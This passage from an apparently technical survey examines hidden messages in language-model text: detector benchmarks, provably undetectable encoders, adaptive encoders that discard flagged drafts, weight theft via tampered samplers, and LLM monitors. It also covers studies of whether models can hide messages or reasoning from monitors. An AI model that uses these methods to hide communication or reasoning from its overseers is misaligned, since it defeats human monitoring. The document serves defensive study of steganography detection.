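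iMEC is the exception. It should also preserve the distribution, but it produced the highest single F1 in Pang and Bai's comparison, 55%. Its texts had more varied wording than ordinary samples from the same models, and on two of the three models 12–16% of the hidden bits came out wrong. This may mean that the program they tested did not fully match the theory, although chance could also explain the small difference in F1.

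These experiments are too small to settle such differences. Pang and Bai trained and tested with 1,000 texts carrying hidden messages and corresponding clean ones. If there were 1,000 of each, the final test used 400 texts, and the accuracy of random guessing would have a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. A test of that size could easily miss a slight distortion.

Such a distortion still adds up over many messages, as a small bias in surprisal does. Suppose a classifier flags 56% of an encoder's texts and 44% of clean ones. Over 400 texts from one sender, it would flag about 224 if all carried payloads and 176 if none did. If its mistakes are independent, that gap is almost five standard deviations.

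CLstega's 50% has a different explanation. The sender picks an ordinary human text and fine-tunes a language model so that its predictions about certain words in that text encode the message. Since the text never changes, no classifier could find anything in it. But the receiver needs the fine-tuned model, which is specific to that message, so the model carries the information. A defender would do better to watch for the transfer of the model.

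### Machine writing as the giveaway

Pang's results in the last two rows show the main weakness of the usual benchmarks. Llama 2's ordinary output was as easy to distinguish from human reviews as its output carrying a payload. This held for all four models in the experiment. With TS-CSW, F1 ranged from 84% to 88% for both ordinary and Discop samples.

The classifier had learned to recognise machine writing. Most of the field's test sets allow this because they follow the standard procedure described by Yan and colleagues, which uses human sentences as the clean text, gives their opening words to a language model, and uses the model's continuations as the text carrying hidden messages. Every text with a hidden message is therefore also machine-written, so a classifier can fit the labels without separating the two.

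Pang's formula for the divergence makes the problem precise. Let H be the distribution of human texts, M the model's ordinary output and S the output of the encoder. Then

D(H‖S) = D(H‖M) + Σ H(x) log₂(M(x)/S(x)),

where D is KL divergence and the sum runs over all possible texts x. If the encoder preserves the model's distribution, S equals M, every logarithm is zero, and the second term disappears. All that remains for a classifier to detect is D(H‖M), the difference between people and the model.

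The second term can also be negative. An encoder that distorts the model's distribution may happen to move it closer to human writing. Such a benchmark would then rank it above an encoder that leaves the distribution unchanged, even though the distorting encoder is easier to detect when all the defender's clean traffic is machine-written.

The high accuracies that Bai and colleagues report need the same caution. They attribute their classifiers' success to a human-like sense of fluency and plausibility. That may be right, but GPT-2's prose often lacked both even without a payload, so the classifiers may have been detecting machine writing rather than hidden messages. The main tests included no ordinary GPT-2 samples, which could have separated the two explanations. The results for Discop point to machine writing. A version of Llama trained for general use distinguished Discop's output from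 human film reviews with 85% accuracy, and if Discop was working as designed, its payloads cannot have contributed to that figure.

Unfinished sentences can also give the classifier an easy clue. Yan and colleagues report that encoders in current experiments usually stop as soon as they have hidden the whole message, even in mid-sentence. A classifier can score well by learning to flag unfinished texts, but its score would fall sharply against an encoder that finished its sentences.

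Whether human writing is the right comparison depends on what the defender monitors. On a forum where people are supposed to write their own posts, machine writing is at least a reason to look closer, though many innocent users also write with AI. Pang has this setting in mind, and Yan and colleagues likewise complain that encoders tested only against model output may still stand out among human texts. When a company monitors its own chatbot, every output is machine-written, so a classifier that detects machine writing would flag nearly everything. The company instead needs clean samples from the same model, with the same prompts and settings, and cut off in the same places.

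### Unfamiliar encoders, models and topics

A defender rarely knows which encoder an attacker will use, so a classifier has to work on text unlike its training data. Bai and colleagues tested this by training on texts from one encoder and testing on texts from the other two. They also trained on one kind of text, such as film reviews, and tested on another.

Changing the encoder sometimes reduced performance only slightly. Llama's performance barely fell between ADG and arithmetic coding, whose outputs had similar statistics. Performance fell much more when the subject matter changed, especially when tweets were involved. A fragment that looks suspicious in a film review may be normal in a tweet. Both results are consistent with a classifier having learned how GPT-2's writing differs from one particular kind of human writing, since that difference stays much the same when only the encoder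 changes.

To get around the problem, they trained a general version of Llama on a mixture of datasets and compared it with older detectors trained on the material used in the test. On film reviews, the general model scored 94% against arithmetic coding and 92% against ADG, about 20 percentage points above the best older detectors. It also beat the version of Llama trained specifically on those reviews, which scored 89% in both cases. A varied training set may work better, or the mixture may have contained similar material.

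The general model did worse on news. It scored 81% against arithmetic coding and 77% against Huffman coding, where R-BiLSTM-C, an older detector that combines recurrent and convolutional layers, scored 79%. The general model also flagged 12.4% of human news sentences, compared with 5.3% of human film reviews, so an operator who set the threshold on film reviews would get more than twice the rate of false alarms on news.

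These experiments provide little evidence about whether a classifier trained on one language model's text works on another's, because the texts with hidden messages in the main datasets all came from GPT-2. Current chat models write far more coherently and leave less capacity for hidden data. Pang and Bai measured average entropies of only 0.7 to 2.1 bits per token in their three chat models, whereas Discop reached 5.5 bits per word in Xiang and colleagues' experiments, which requires a much less predictable model. A classifier trained on text from such a model may have learned signs that do not occur in a chat model's output.

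### When hidden messages are rare

Benchmarks contain as many payloads as clean texts, but in real traffic payloads may be so rare that most flags are false, as in the earlier example of 100 payloads in a million responses. If a fraction p of texts carry payloads, and a detector flags a fraction s of those and a fraction f of clean texts, the share of its flags that are correct is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

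If one text in 10,000 contains a hidden message, and a classifier catches 95% of those texts but also flags 1% of clean ones, only 0.94% of the texts it flags contain a hidden message.

Published classifiers do worse. The general version of Llama caught 76% of Discop's texts and flagged 5.3% of human film reviews. If one text in 10,000 again carried a payload, about one flag in 700 would be correct. This estimate is generous, because much of the 76% probably came from recognising machine writing.

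For half of the flags to be correct at 95% sensitivity, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. Confirming such a rate takes far more data than these studies used. If a classifier flags none of n clean texts, the defender can be 95% confident only that its true false-positive rate is below about 3/n. The classifier would therefore have to process about 31,500 clean texts without a false alarm, whereas the general version of Llama was tested on 1,000 human texts of each kind.

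A second test on the flagged texts helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. With the same error rates and fully independent errors, it would raise the share of correct flags from 0.94% to about 47%. However, two classifiers trained on the same data tend to misclassify the same texts.

Counting flags by sender is often more useful. If someone hides a payload in each of 20 texts, a classifier with 95% sensitivity flags about 19 of them. An honest sender has a 1% chance of a flag on each text, so the chance of five or more flags in 20 texts is less than two in a million if errors are independent. But they may not be. The classifier may flag almost every text from an honest sender who habitually writes in fragments or about a subject missing from the training data. Counting also doesn't help when a sender hides one short message in a single text.

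### Encoders that adapt to the classifier

Bai and colleagues published their code and trained models, so other researchers can check the results. But an adaptive encoder can also run the classifier on its own texts before sending them and discard any that are flagged. If the classifier catches 95% of them, one in 20 still gets through, and an automated encoder can easily produce 20 drafts. The measured sensitivity of 95% is therefore almost no guide to how often the classifier would catch messages from such an encoder.

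Screening texts in this way can itself be detectable. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an honest sender should have about five texts flagged in every 500, and the chance of having none is below 1%. Having no flagged texts among thousands is therefore suspicious, although a careful encoder could let through the occasional flagged text.

Much of this adaptation has already happened in published research. Papers that propose new encoders routinely test them against published classifiers, most often FCN, TS-RNN, TS-CSW, R-BiLSTM-C and another convolutional network, according to Yan and colleagues. Encoders that fail these tests are less likely to be published, so good results against these five classifiers partly reflect selection. A defender can get a less biased result by testing an encoder against a classifier its designers have never had access to.

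The defender can respond by retraining on texts from the new encoder, which requires either reliably labelled samples of its output or enough knowledge of the method to reproduce it. The retrained classifier can then detect whatever distortion remains, until the encoder changes again. If the defender publishes each new version, an attacker can adapt the encoder to it. Keeping the classifier private slows this down, but an attacker who can see which messages get blocked can still learn something about it.

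Pang's experiments come closest to measuring the effect of retraining, although the encoders adapted to human writing in general rather than to a particular classifier. Pang trained new classifiers for each test, so their training data included examples of the altered output. On film reviews, F1 scores fell from about 80–92% to 61–80%. On Chinese social media posts, some fell to around 50% or below.

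The same change also made payload-free text harder to detect. TS-CSW's F1 fell from 84% to 70% on ordinary samples from Llama 2, and from 84% to 65% on Discop's output. So most of the loss came from machine writing looking more human, and the retrained classifiers' remaining success may have come from it still not looking human enough. Neither figure is strong evidence of whether retraining would find a payload for a provider whose clean text comes from the same model. Pang and Bai's results are more relevant to that provider, because they trained TS-CSW afresh on each encoder's own output, which is all that retraining can offer. It still did no better than guessing against Discop.

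## When no test on the text can work

If texts with hidden messages have exactly the same distribution as ordinary model output, no detector can tell them apart from the text alone. Some encoders achieve this, so a better classifier would not have helped against Discop. The proof is short, but it rests on several assumptions that hold much better for a tampered sampler than for a model that hides content through its own weights.

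### The limit on every detector

Call the cover distribution C and the distribution of texts with payloads S. Cachin defined a system as ε-secure if the KL divergence D(C‖S) is at most ε, and as perfectly secure if it is zero. His bound follows from a property of KL divergence: merging outcomes can lower it but never raise it. Every detector merges outcomes, because it sorts all possible texts into two piles, flagged and passed. Suppose it flags a share α of clean texts and misses a share β of texts with payloads. The divergence between the piles is at most the divergence between the texts:

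α log₂(α/(1−β)) + (1−α) log₂((1−α)/β) ≤ D(C‖S).

In the earlier example, honest writers picked "begin" 75% of the time and the encoder picked it half the time, a divergence of 0.19 bits per letter. A warden who accepts false alarms on 1% of honest letters can catch at most 16% of the encoder's letters. This bound is loose here, because his best test flags one in 25 of the letters that contain "start" and catches only 2% of the encoder's letters. If he judges letters in batches of ten, the divergence is 1.9 bits and the bound rises to 75%. For batches of a hundred, the bound is practically 100%.

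At zero divergence, the inequality holds only if α = 1−β. A detector that flags 1% of clean texts then also flags 1% of texts with payloads, which is no better than chance. Testing larger batches doesn't help either, provided that the whole sequence of texts has the same distribution as a sequence of clean texts. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, points out that this condition matters because messages may depend on one another. For example, a prisoner whose letters each look innocent can still reveal that he is hiding something by sending the same letter twice.

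### Detection as codebreaking

Cachin's bound applies even to a detector with unlimited computing power. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) sets a more practical standard, which requires only that no detector that runs in a feasible time can distinguish text with a hidden message from ordinary text.

A game defines this standard. The warden faces a machine that either hides messages or produces ordinary texts of the same length, and he must work out which. He knows the cover distribution and everything about the hiding method except the secret key, and he chooses the messages to hide. His advantage is the difference between how often he answers "hidden" when the machine hides messages and how often he gives that answer when it produces ordinary texts. The system is secure if that advantage is negligible.

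In the 2009 journal version, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford describe a simple system that meets the standard. The encoder draws an ordinary text, and a function that depends on the key turns it into a 0 or a 1. If the result matches the bit to be hidden, the encoder sends the text. Otherwise it draws another text and sends that one whatever its bit. A text with probability P has a P/2 chance of being sent on the first draw and a P/2 chance on the second, so its overall probability is still P. The receiver gets the right bit about three times in four, which is enough if the encoder repeats each bit many times.

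This calculation treats the keyed function's outputs as coin flips, which a real function only imitates, as a good cipher does. Even so, a warden could detect the hidden messages only if the function could be broken, meaning that its outputs could be told apart from true coin flips. He has no advantage in the game when the system uses true coin flips. If he gained one when it used the keyed function, anyone could tell the two apart by building the system around each and comparing how well he did.

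An encoder that can only draw samples needs many of them to achieve this security. Hopper and colleagues prove that if such a system has to work for any cover distribution, it can hide at most log₂ t bits in a block of text by drawing t candidates. Hiding ten bits therefore takes about a thousand candidates, and hiding twenty takes about a million. This limits someone who can only request answers through an API, but an attacker inside the server can read the token probabilities directly and avoid the repeated sampling.

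Hopper and colleagues also argue that secure steganography is impossible without one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Ordinary cryptography depends on these functions. *Provably Secure Steganography Does Not Necessarily Imply One-Way Functions* (Berndt and Liśkiewicz, 2016) disputes this argument and presents a system it describes as unconditionally secure. If the paper is right, even a breakthrough in codebreaking might not give the defender a working detector.

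### A perfect encoder with four tokens

Zero divergence is easy to achieve when the probabilities are convenient. Suppose a model can continue a sentence with any of four words.

| Word | Probability | Payload bits |
|---|---|---|
| good | 1/2 | 0 |
| fine | 1/4 | 10 |
| nice | 1/8 | 110 |
| great | 1/8 | 111 |

The encoder first encrypts the payload, which makes its bits look like coin flips. It then reads bits until they match an entry in the table, outputs the word for that entry, and repeats. The encrypted payload 011010111 splits into 0, 110, 10 and 111, and becomes "good", "nice", "fine" and "great". The receiver looks up the words, joins the bits and decrypts them.

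Random-looking bits begin with 0 half the time, with 10 a quarter of the time, and with 110 or 111 an eighth of the time each, so every word appears exactly as often as in ordinary sampling. The average payload is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits per token, which is also the entropy of the distribution. Because this encoder matches every probability, it can't be detected by tests such as Kolmogorov-Smirnov, which could detect the earlier encoder that matched only the average surprisal.

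The argument only works if the payload is encrypted. In standard ASCII, every eighth bit of English text is 0, so an unencrypted payload would produce "good" too often.

A perfectly secure encoder produces text with exactly the cover distribution. The receiver recovers the payload from the text and the key, so the payload can't contain more information than the text does, which is the entropy of that distribution. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) shows that for sources with finite memory, the rate approaches this limit as the encoder works on longer blocks.

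### Extending the method to any probabilities

Real token probabilities are rarely powers of two. A coupling handles this by pairing two distributions in a table. Each cell gives the probability of one payload value together with one token. Each row must add up to the probability of its payload value, and each column to the probability of its token. Here is a coupling of one random bit with the two-token distribution used earlier, 0.6 and 0.4.

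| | Likelier token | Other token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload bit 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Payload bit 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

To send a 0, the encoder always picks the likelier token. To send a 1, it picks that token a fifth of the time and the other token four fifths of the time. Both tokens therefore appear at the frequencies the model gives them, whereas the earlier encoder, which used each token half the time, diverged by 0.029 bits per token. However, the receiver can no longer be sure of each bit, because the likelier token means 0 only five times out of six. On average, a token conveys 0.61 bits about the payload out of the 0.97 available, so the receiver needs later tokens to resolve the remaining uncertainty.

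In *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022) proved that a procedure is perfectly secure in Cachin's sense if and only if it comes from a coupling. The most efficient of these procedures use the coupling with the lowest joint entropy, which is the entropy of the payload and text taken together. The information the text gives about the payload equals the entropy of the payload plus the entropy of the text minus the joint entropy. The first two are fixed, so lowering the joint entropy increases this information.

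Finding the best table is NP-hard, so no known method is fast enough for large cases. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (Sokota et al., 2024) reports that the best fast approximation guarantees a joint entropy within about 0.53 bits of the minimum. Even the fast methods can't handle a table with a column for every possible text, so the encoder works token by token. At each step, it couples the next-token probabilities with the part of the payload the receiver is still most uncertain about. Pang and Bai (2025) object that the approximation error wastes capacity at every step.

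In several later schemes, the sender and receiver share the random numbers used to sample tokens. The sender shifts each number by an amount that depends on the payload, wrapping round from 1 to 0. A uniformly random number is still uniformly random after such a shift, so the token frequencies don't change. Discop, an early scheme of this type, requires the receiver to recover bits from each token separately, and loses capacity whenever different payload values lead to the same token.

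Two schemes published in 2026 instead track all the payloads that are still possible and use each token to narrow them down. A token with probability 1/8 rules out about seven eighths of the candidates, so it conveys about 3 bits, its surprisal. This is why the rate comes so close to the entropy. Yan and Murawaki (2026), in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, compared their scheme with older ones on GPT-2, hiding 128 random bits at a time. For Discop and Meteor, the table shows the better of each scheme's two versions. The last column gives the number of tokens after which the divergence adds up to 1 bit, at which point a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% could catch at most 53% of payloads.

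| Encoder | Share of entropy used | Divergence per token | Tokens until total reaches 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and Murawaki | 99.98% | 0 | Never |
| SparSamp | 96.8% | 0 | Never |
| Discop | 95.2% | 0 | Never |
| iMEC (coupling) | 71.4% | 0 | Never |
| Arithmetic coding | 99.8% | 0.00195 bits | About 510 |
| ADG | 81.6% | 0.00016 bits | About 6,250 |
| Meteor | 82.1% | 0.041 bits | About 24 |

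The zeros come from mathematical proofs, so a faulty program could still leave a trace. The value for Meteor is disputed. *Shifting-Merging* (2025) describes Meteor as perfectly secure, while Yan and Murawaki argue that it inevitably distorts the distribution when it divides the probability range. They may disagree because the ideal algorithm differs from a program with rounding.

GPT-2 had about 5.9 bits of entropy per token in these tests, far more than a current chat model. The method in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (Pang and Bai, 2026) used 98.4% of the available entropy on Mistral and 99.1% on Qwen2, two chat models with about 7 billion parameters, but this came to only 0.8 and 1.6 bits per token. At those rates, a 500-token answer hides 400 to 800 bits, and a thief needs 10 trillion tokens at the lower rate, or 5 trillion at the higher, to steal the one-terabyte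 model from the earlier example.

### What the proofs assume

A working leak is guaranteed to escape every test on the text only if the sender and receiver share a key, the encoder knows the cover distribution exactly, the defender doesn't have the seed, and the text arrives unaltered.

An insider who installs a tampered sampler can easily put a key in it, and may not even need a shared secret. Cachin's kind of security is impossible without one, because an unlimited warden could do anything the receiver can. But in *Public Key Steganography*, von Ahn and Hopper (2004) constructed systems that are secure against computationally limited wardens without a shared secret. The sampler would then need only a public key. A defender who found that key would have proof of tampering but couldn't identify or read the earlier messages.

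Keys are easy to misuse. Yan and Murawaki warn that reusing the same randomness can expose a bias. For example, if a sampler restarted its random sequence for every answer, the same prompt and payload would always produce the same text. Normal sampling at ordinary temperatures would almost never repeat a long answer word for word, so repeating a prompt would reveal the fault.

Exact knowledge of the cover distribution used to seem the least realistic condition for perfectly secure steganography. In *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009) thought it unlikely that anyone would ever build a perfectly secure system for complex covers such as digital media, because neither side knows the source perfectly. Unlike the physical source of a photograph, a language model computes the probability of every token, so an attacker inside the server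 can read the same probabilities that the honest sampler would use.

An attacker who intercepts the text outside the server and re-encodes it with a copy of the model is less sure of the server's token probabilities. The proof guarantees only that the output matches the copy, and the copy needs the same prompt, weights and settings to match the server. In the textbook example with "all", "the", "your" and "that", a perfect encoder at temperature 1 diverges by 0.12 bits per token from a server that runs at 0.5, four times the divergence of the crude encoder that replaced probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 with equal ones. If the defender expects human writing, even an exact copy of the model produces the wrong distribution.

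Hopper and colleagues say the weakest point of their constructions is the assumption of a perfect source to sample from. Their encoder has to draw several independent continuations of the same conversation. Software can do this by going back to an earlier state, but a person writing a second reply would still remember the first.

The proofs also assume that the defender doesn't know the honest sampler's random choices. A provider that records the seed does know them, and an encoder that must output the one text the seed produces can't hide a message in its choices. In Pang and Bai's threat model, the warden lacks only the shared key. But their proof compares the encoder with a sampler whose randomness the warden doesn't control, so it doesn't apply to a provider that fixes the seed.

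Changing the text interferes with the receiver's decoding without making the payload easier to detect. In Yan and Murawaki's scheme, cutting an answer short before the encoder has finished destroys the whole payload. An encoder can add redundancy so that the payload survives edits, but then the same amount of text carries less hidden data.

Decoding can also fail when nobody edits the text, because the receiver sees characters and has to divide them into tokens again. A model might produce "unhappy" as "un" and "happy", while the receiver's software reads it as a single token. The receiver then uses the wrong probabilities from that point on and may lose the rest of the payload. An encoder can prevent this by avoiding ambiguous tokens, but that changes the distribution of the output. If such tokens make up 1% of ordinary output, a 500-token text with no hidden message has only a 0.7% chance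 of containing none, so a provider that logs the tokens would soon notice their absence.

Numerical differences can have the same effect. The sender and receiver must compute the same probabilities, and a slight hardware difference can move the boundary between two tokens. Yan and Murawaki used higher-precision arithmetic throughout because ordinary precision could make extraction fail. Pang and Bai recovered every message in their tests, but assumed that both sides have the same full access to the model.

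### Small errors over many tokens

Rounding can also make an otherwise perfect encoder detectable. Yan and Murawaki give the example of a 16-bit payload, which has 65,536 possible values. A token with probability 0.65 should correspond to 42,598.4 of them, but it has to get a whole number. It gets 42,599, which raises its probability to 0.650009. That error is harmless, but rounding errors can grow because each later token divides up fewer remaining values. When only three are left, every token's probability has to be a multiple of one third. Their final scheme avoids this by rotating the payload's position by a fresh random amount at each step.

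KL divergences add up from token to token, and Pinsker's inequality uses the total to limit how reliable any test can be. If the total is D bits, the total variation distance between encoded and ordinary text is at most the square root of 0.35 × D. Arithmetic coding diverges by 0.00195 bits per token, so the best possible test of whether a text came from the encoder is right at most 63% of the time for 100 tokens and at most 91% for 1,000. A provider with the exact model and enough traffic from one source could therefore hope to detect an encoder that looks nearly perfect in a short test.

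An attacker who steals a whole model has very little margin for error. To send one terabyte at 1.6 bits per token while keeping the total divergence below 1 bit, the encoder must keep the average divergence below 2 × 10⁻¹³ bits per token. Divergence grows roughly with the square of the relative error in the probabilities, so the encoder has to get each probability right to about one part in two million. But the defender would need similar precision to exploit a larger error, and the probabilities may ordinarily differ by more than that from one server to another.

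The same squaring produces the square root law. Suppose an imperfect encoder uses m out of n positions, chosen at random, and samples honestly elsewhere. The average bias at each position is then m/n of the bias at the positions it uses. In the 0.6/0.4 example, the total divergence is about

n × 0.03 × (m/n)² = 0.03 m²/n bits.

The total is 0.72 bits whether the earlier encoder uses 490 of 10,000 positions or 4,900 of a million. If it keeps to the original rate and uses 49,000 of the million, the total rises to 72 bits and detection becomes almost certain.

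Ker states the law for covers made of independent random bits, and adds that if the payload grows more slowly than the square root of the cover's length, every detector becomes arbitrarily inaccurate. Filler, Ker and Fridrich extended the result to Markov chains, in which each element depends on those just before it. The law doesn't constrain perfect encoders. Wang and Moulin proved in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* that a perfect encoder's payload can grow in direct proportion to the length of the text if the covers are independent.

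Imperfect encoders also need long keys if the defender has unlimited computing power. Ker reports that the key must grow at least in proportion to the payload for the law to hold. Otherwise such a defender could try every key and check whether the positions each one selects show a bias. Real defenders can't search that many keys, so a short key with a good cipher may be enough in practice.

A payload spread over thousands of accounts leaves only a faint trace in each, so detection depends largely on how well the defender combines evidence across them. Ker described the contest between a sender who divides the payload and a defender who pools the results as an unsolved game, and in 2010 he knew of no good strategy for pooling. Ker's defender knows that all the covers come from one sender, whereas a provider may first have to work out which accounts belong to the same customer.

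### A model that hides content through its own weights

The proofs describe an encoder that controls the random choice of each token. A model with an honest sampler doesn't control that choice, because the model only supplies the probabilities and the sampler picks the token. The model can convey a payload only by making the probabilities depend on it.

In principle, these changes could cancel out. If a model gives "begin" a probability of 1 for one payload bit and "start" a probability of 1 for the other, each word appears half the time over many random payloads. A defender who has only the text and expects equal frequencies wouldn't notice the change. But the model gives one word a probability of 1 each time, and the clean version doesn't. If the text keeps the cover distribution, every bit that the model conveys through its probabilities reduces the entropy left for the sampler by one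 bit. A defender with a clean copy can measure that loss. It wouldn't prove a leak, because harmless fine-tuning can also make a model more predictable.

A cipher-like keyed function is harder to build into a network than into a sampler. In Hopper and colleagues' proof, the payload is only as well hidden as the keyed function is unpredictable. The main TrojanStego scheme uses fixed groups of tokens, which are far simpler than a cipher, and a defender who suspects such a scheme can search for them. Nobody has shown that a language model can learn a cryptographically strong function and use it to choose its words while writing fluently.

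The model also lacks the counter that Hopper and colleagues' basic system uses to get fresh randomness for every message. A network with fixed weights computes the same probabilities whenever it receives the same context. A defender can therefore plant a secret in a prompt and compare the probabilities before and after changing only the secret. Hopper and colleagues also describe a version that derives a fresh value from text already sent. A more elaborate model might use this method to vary its code within an answer, but its first few probabilities would still depend only on the prompt.

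Exact knowledge of the cover distribution is doubtful as well. A fine-tuned model keeps no separate copy of its original probabilities and can only approximate them through training, which is bound to leave some divergence. The square root law then applies if the detector has the original model as a reference. The available experiments are consistent with this. Three people who judged texts from Yan and Murawaki's perfect sampler were right 47–51% of the time, depending on the model, whereas the annotators in the TrojanStego study were right about 80% of the time by majority vote. The tests differed too much for an exact comparison, but only TrojanStego's fine-tuned models left visible oddities.

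A model that learned to hide content during its original training may have no clean version. Without one, it isn't clear which distribution to compare S with, so Cachin's theorem can't guarantee that the payload is undetectable. The defender also has no reference for a statistical test.

### Evidence beyond the text

Cachin's theorem concerns only the evidence that the detector receives. Two distributions of texts can be identical even when the joint distributions of text and other evidence differ. For example, a text can be ordinary on its own but differ from the one that the recorded seed should have produced. Adding evidence never lowers the divergence, and a single extra item can raise it from zero to a level that makes detection easy.

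*New breakthrough enables perfectly secure digital communications*, an Oxford Sparks article on the coupling method, warns users about such side channels, for instance the discovery of a steganography app on someone's phone. A provider can likewise inspect the sampling code on its servers or check whether a text helps its receiver more than it should.

The defender can instead reduce the entropy of the output, which requires no detection. A stricter format or a lower temperature reduces the maximum amount of hidden data that a perfect encoder can carry. An attacker who wants a higher rate has to depart from the cover distribution, and the defender's tests can look for that divergence.

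## Trusted models that read for hidden content

The security proofs for a perfect sampler don't cover a model that hides content through its own choice of words, and such a model may leave signs that a careful reader would notice. A defender can look for these signs by asking a second language model, the monitor, whether anything in the text seems out of place. The monitor needs no access to the suspected model's probabilities and usually no extra training. Because it also processes the text's meaning, it can detect a stray calculation in an answer about travel, which a perplexity filter would miss if the words were common. Dimgba and Williams's detector, by contrast, uses two small language models only to supply scores to a classifier. Anwar and colleagues call current practice informal because it often depends on whether reasoning looks illegible or suspicious to another model.

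### How a monitor reaches a verdict

The defender writes one set of instructions for the monitor and reuses it for every text. The instructions describe the threat, perhaps with a list of warning signs, and can include labelled examples. Along with the text, the monitor usually gets the task that the suspected model was working on, because a column of figures that is normal in a tax return would be out of place in a poem.

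The monitor then returns a verdict with a short explanation. In *NEST*, Karpov (2026) asked for a yes or no and a confidence between 0 and 1. Schulz and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, for one to three sentences of explanation and then a suspicion score from 1 to 10. They told it to ignore arithmetic errors and messy reasoning, which are signs of a poor answer rather than a hidden message. Neither study gave the monitor labelled examples.

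The defender sets a threshold on clean text, as with a perplexity filter. Schulz and colleagues scored clean answers and answers to which they had openly added a payload, for instance as a row of digits. The clean answers averaged 1.0 to 1.5 and those with a payload 7.0 to 9.9, so many thresholds would have separated them, and they chose 3. They also scored answers in which a program had hidden the payload less openly, mostly in the formatting. The table shows the share of texts that scored above 3.

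| Text | Maths answers | Openings of chat answers | Complete chat answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean answers from a dataset | 6% | 5% | 1% |
| Clean answers by GPT-5-mini | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| The four least visible encodings | 6% | 1–7% | 0–7% |
| A more visible encoding | 9% | 24% | 36% |
| The most visible encoding | Not tested | 67% | 80% |
| Payload added openly | 85–100% | 100% | 98–100% |

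The monitor, GPT-5-mini, flagged the least visible encodings about as often as clean answers from the dataset because it had no information about where the messages were hidden. These encodings are not secure in Cachin's sense, since they leave irregular formatting that a simple program could probably detect. Schulz and colleagues also note that a monitor given the code could decode the messages directly.

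The monitor's instructions may also affect how well it detects hidden content. The monitor caught the "more visible" encoding in 24% of openings and 36% of complete answers, while false alarms on the dataset's clean answers fell from 5% to 1%. Only the instructions for complete answers mentioned hidden information, but complete answers also gave the monitor more context, which may explain some of the improvement.

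The false-positive rate depended on who wrote the clean text. GPT-5-mini flagged up to 6% of the dataset's answers but almost none of its own, so a threshold set on the monitor's own writing would produce more false alarms than expected on text written by others. Most of these percentages come from 235 to 400 texts, too few to confirm a false-positive rate much below 1%. Even a 1% rate is far too high when payloads are rare.

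### A weaker model or a copy

A monitor must be able to notice the payload and must report it honestly. A weaker, older model is easier to trust because it is less capable of sophisticated deception and the defender has had longer to study it, but it may not understand what a stronger model writes.

A copy of the suspected model has the same abilities and knows any code that the model learned in training. Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* that reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs) can teach a model to write in a code and to respond to it at the same time. But the copy may also share the model's reasons for hiding information.

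*Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared how well three models recovered short messages hidden in the same 158 texts. The models received a general encoding rule that didn't specify how the message would appear in the wording. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had written 153 of the texts, recovered 157 messages. GPT-5.4-mini, which had written the other five, recovered 19, and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one.

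This fits the idea that a model reads its own habits best, but Gemini may just be a better decoder. The experiment included only five texts by another author, too few to separate the two explanations. Recovering a message is harder than noticing that one exists, so the two weaker readers might still have flagged some of the texts whose messages they couldn't recover.

OpenAI takes a middle course. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company used the preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the monitor in its main tests of how easily others can follow Astra's behaviour. Karpov used copies as monitors, which is reasonable in an experiment where nobody expects the monitor to lie.

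A copy that the defender doesn't trust can still be useful if it reports a hidden message and explains the code, because a short program can then extract the message and confirm the report. The defender learns very little from a report that a text is clean. Tailor and colleagues used such programs on 7,200 texts and found 168 messages that the models reading the texts had missed.

A monitor's transcription of a hidden message may be a plausible guess in places. When Tailor and colleagues changed one letter of the hidden message in 58 texts, Gemini still returned the original message for 44 of them and the altered one for only four. When they replaced the whole message, it returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases. So Gemini was reading the text, but it seems to have corrected what looked like misspellings.

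### Early tests of what models can hide

*Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether leading models could pass hidden messages and carry out hidden reasoning. Under ordinary conditions, the models couldn't encode even short messages without a monitor detecting them. They could succeed with extra help, such as a scratchpad that the monitor didn't read and a chance to agree on a code.

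A defender has some control over whether a model has a private scratchpad and whether models can agree on a code. A scratchpad lets a model draft a text and check the encoding before sending it, so a monitor should cover every place where the model can write. Preventing agreement on a code is harder, especially between copies of one model. In Tailor and colleagues' experiment, 28% of Gemini's texts contained the message in a pattern that the instructions didn't specify, and Gemini could usually read these patterns back.

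The models that Zolkowski and colleagues tested could also do some basic encoded reasoning, such as tracking a value through a list of instructions that changed it, but they could rarely hide this reasoning in an unrelated answer well enough to evade a monitor. Schulz and colleagues later tried to reproduce the small benefit from hidden reasoning and concluded that it probably didn't come from steganographic reasoning.

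*The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* (Karpov, Adeleke and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models had a rudimentary ability to hide information, which improved markedly when they received explicit guidance on how to do it.

NEST covered far more models, 28 from six families. Each model had to answer an everyday question while encoding a sequence of digits in a code given in the prompt. With four-digit sequences, Claude Opus 4.5 encoded 92% of the digits correctly and got the whole sequence right in 54% of trials. With 16-digit sequences, it encoded 29% of the digits correctly and never got the whole sequence right. These payloads are small, since four digits carry at most 13 bits.

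Karpov also asked five models to solve a maths problem secretly while answering an unrelated question. In 83 trials, none produced hidden reasoning that solved the problem. He concluded that developers don't yet need to monitor agents for steganography, but should keep testing for it.

The study gave each answer and a list of warning signs to a copy of the model that wrote the answer, but the results section reports the accuracy of the encoding and not the monitor's detection or false-positive rate. The scores therefore measure how well models can encode messages, but not how well they can evade a monitor.

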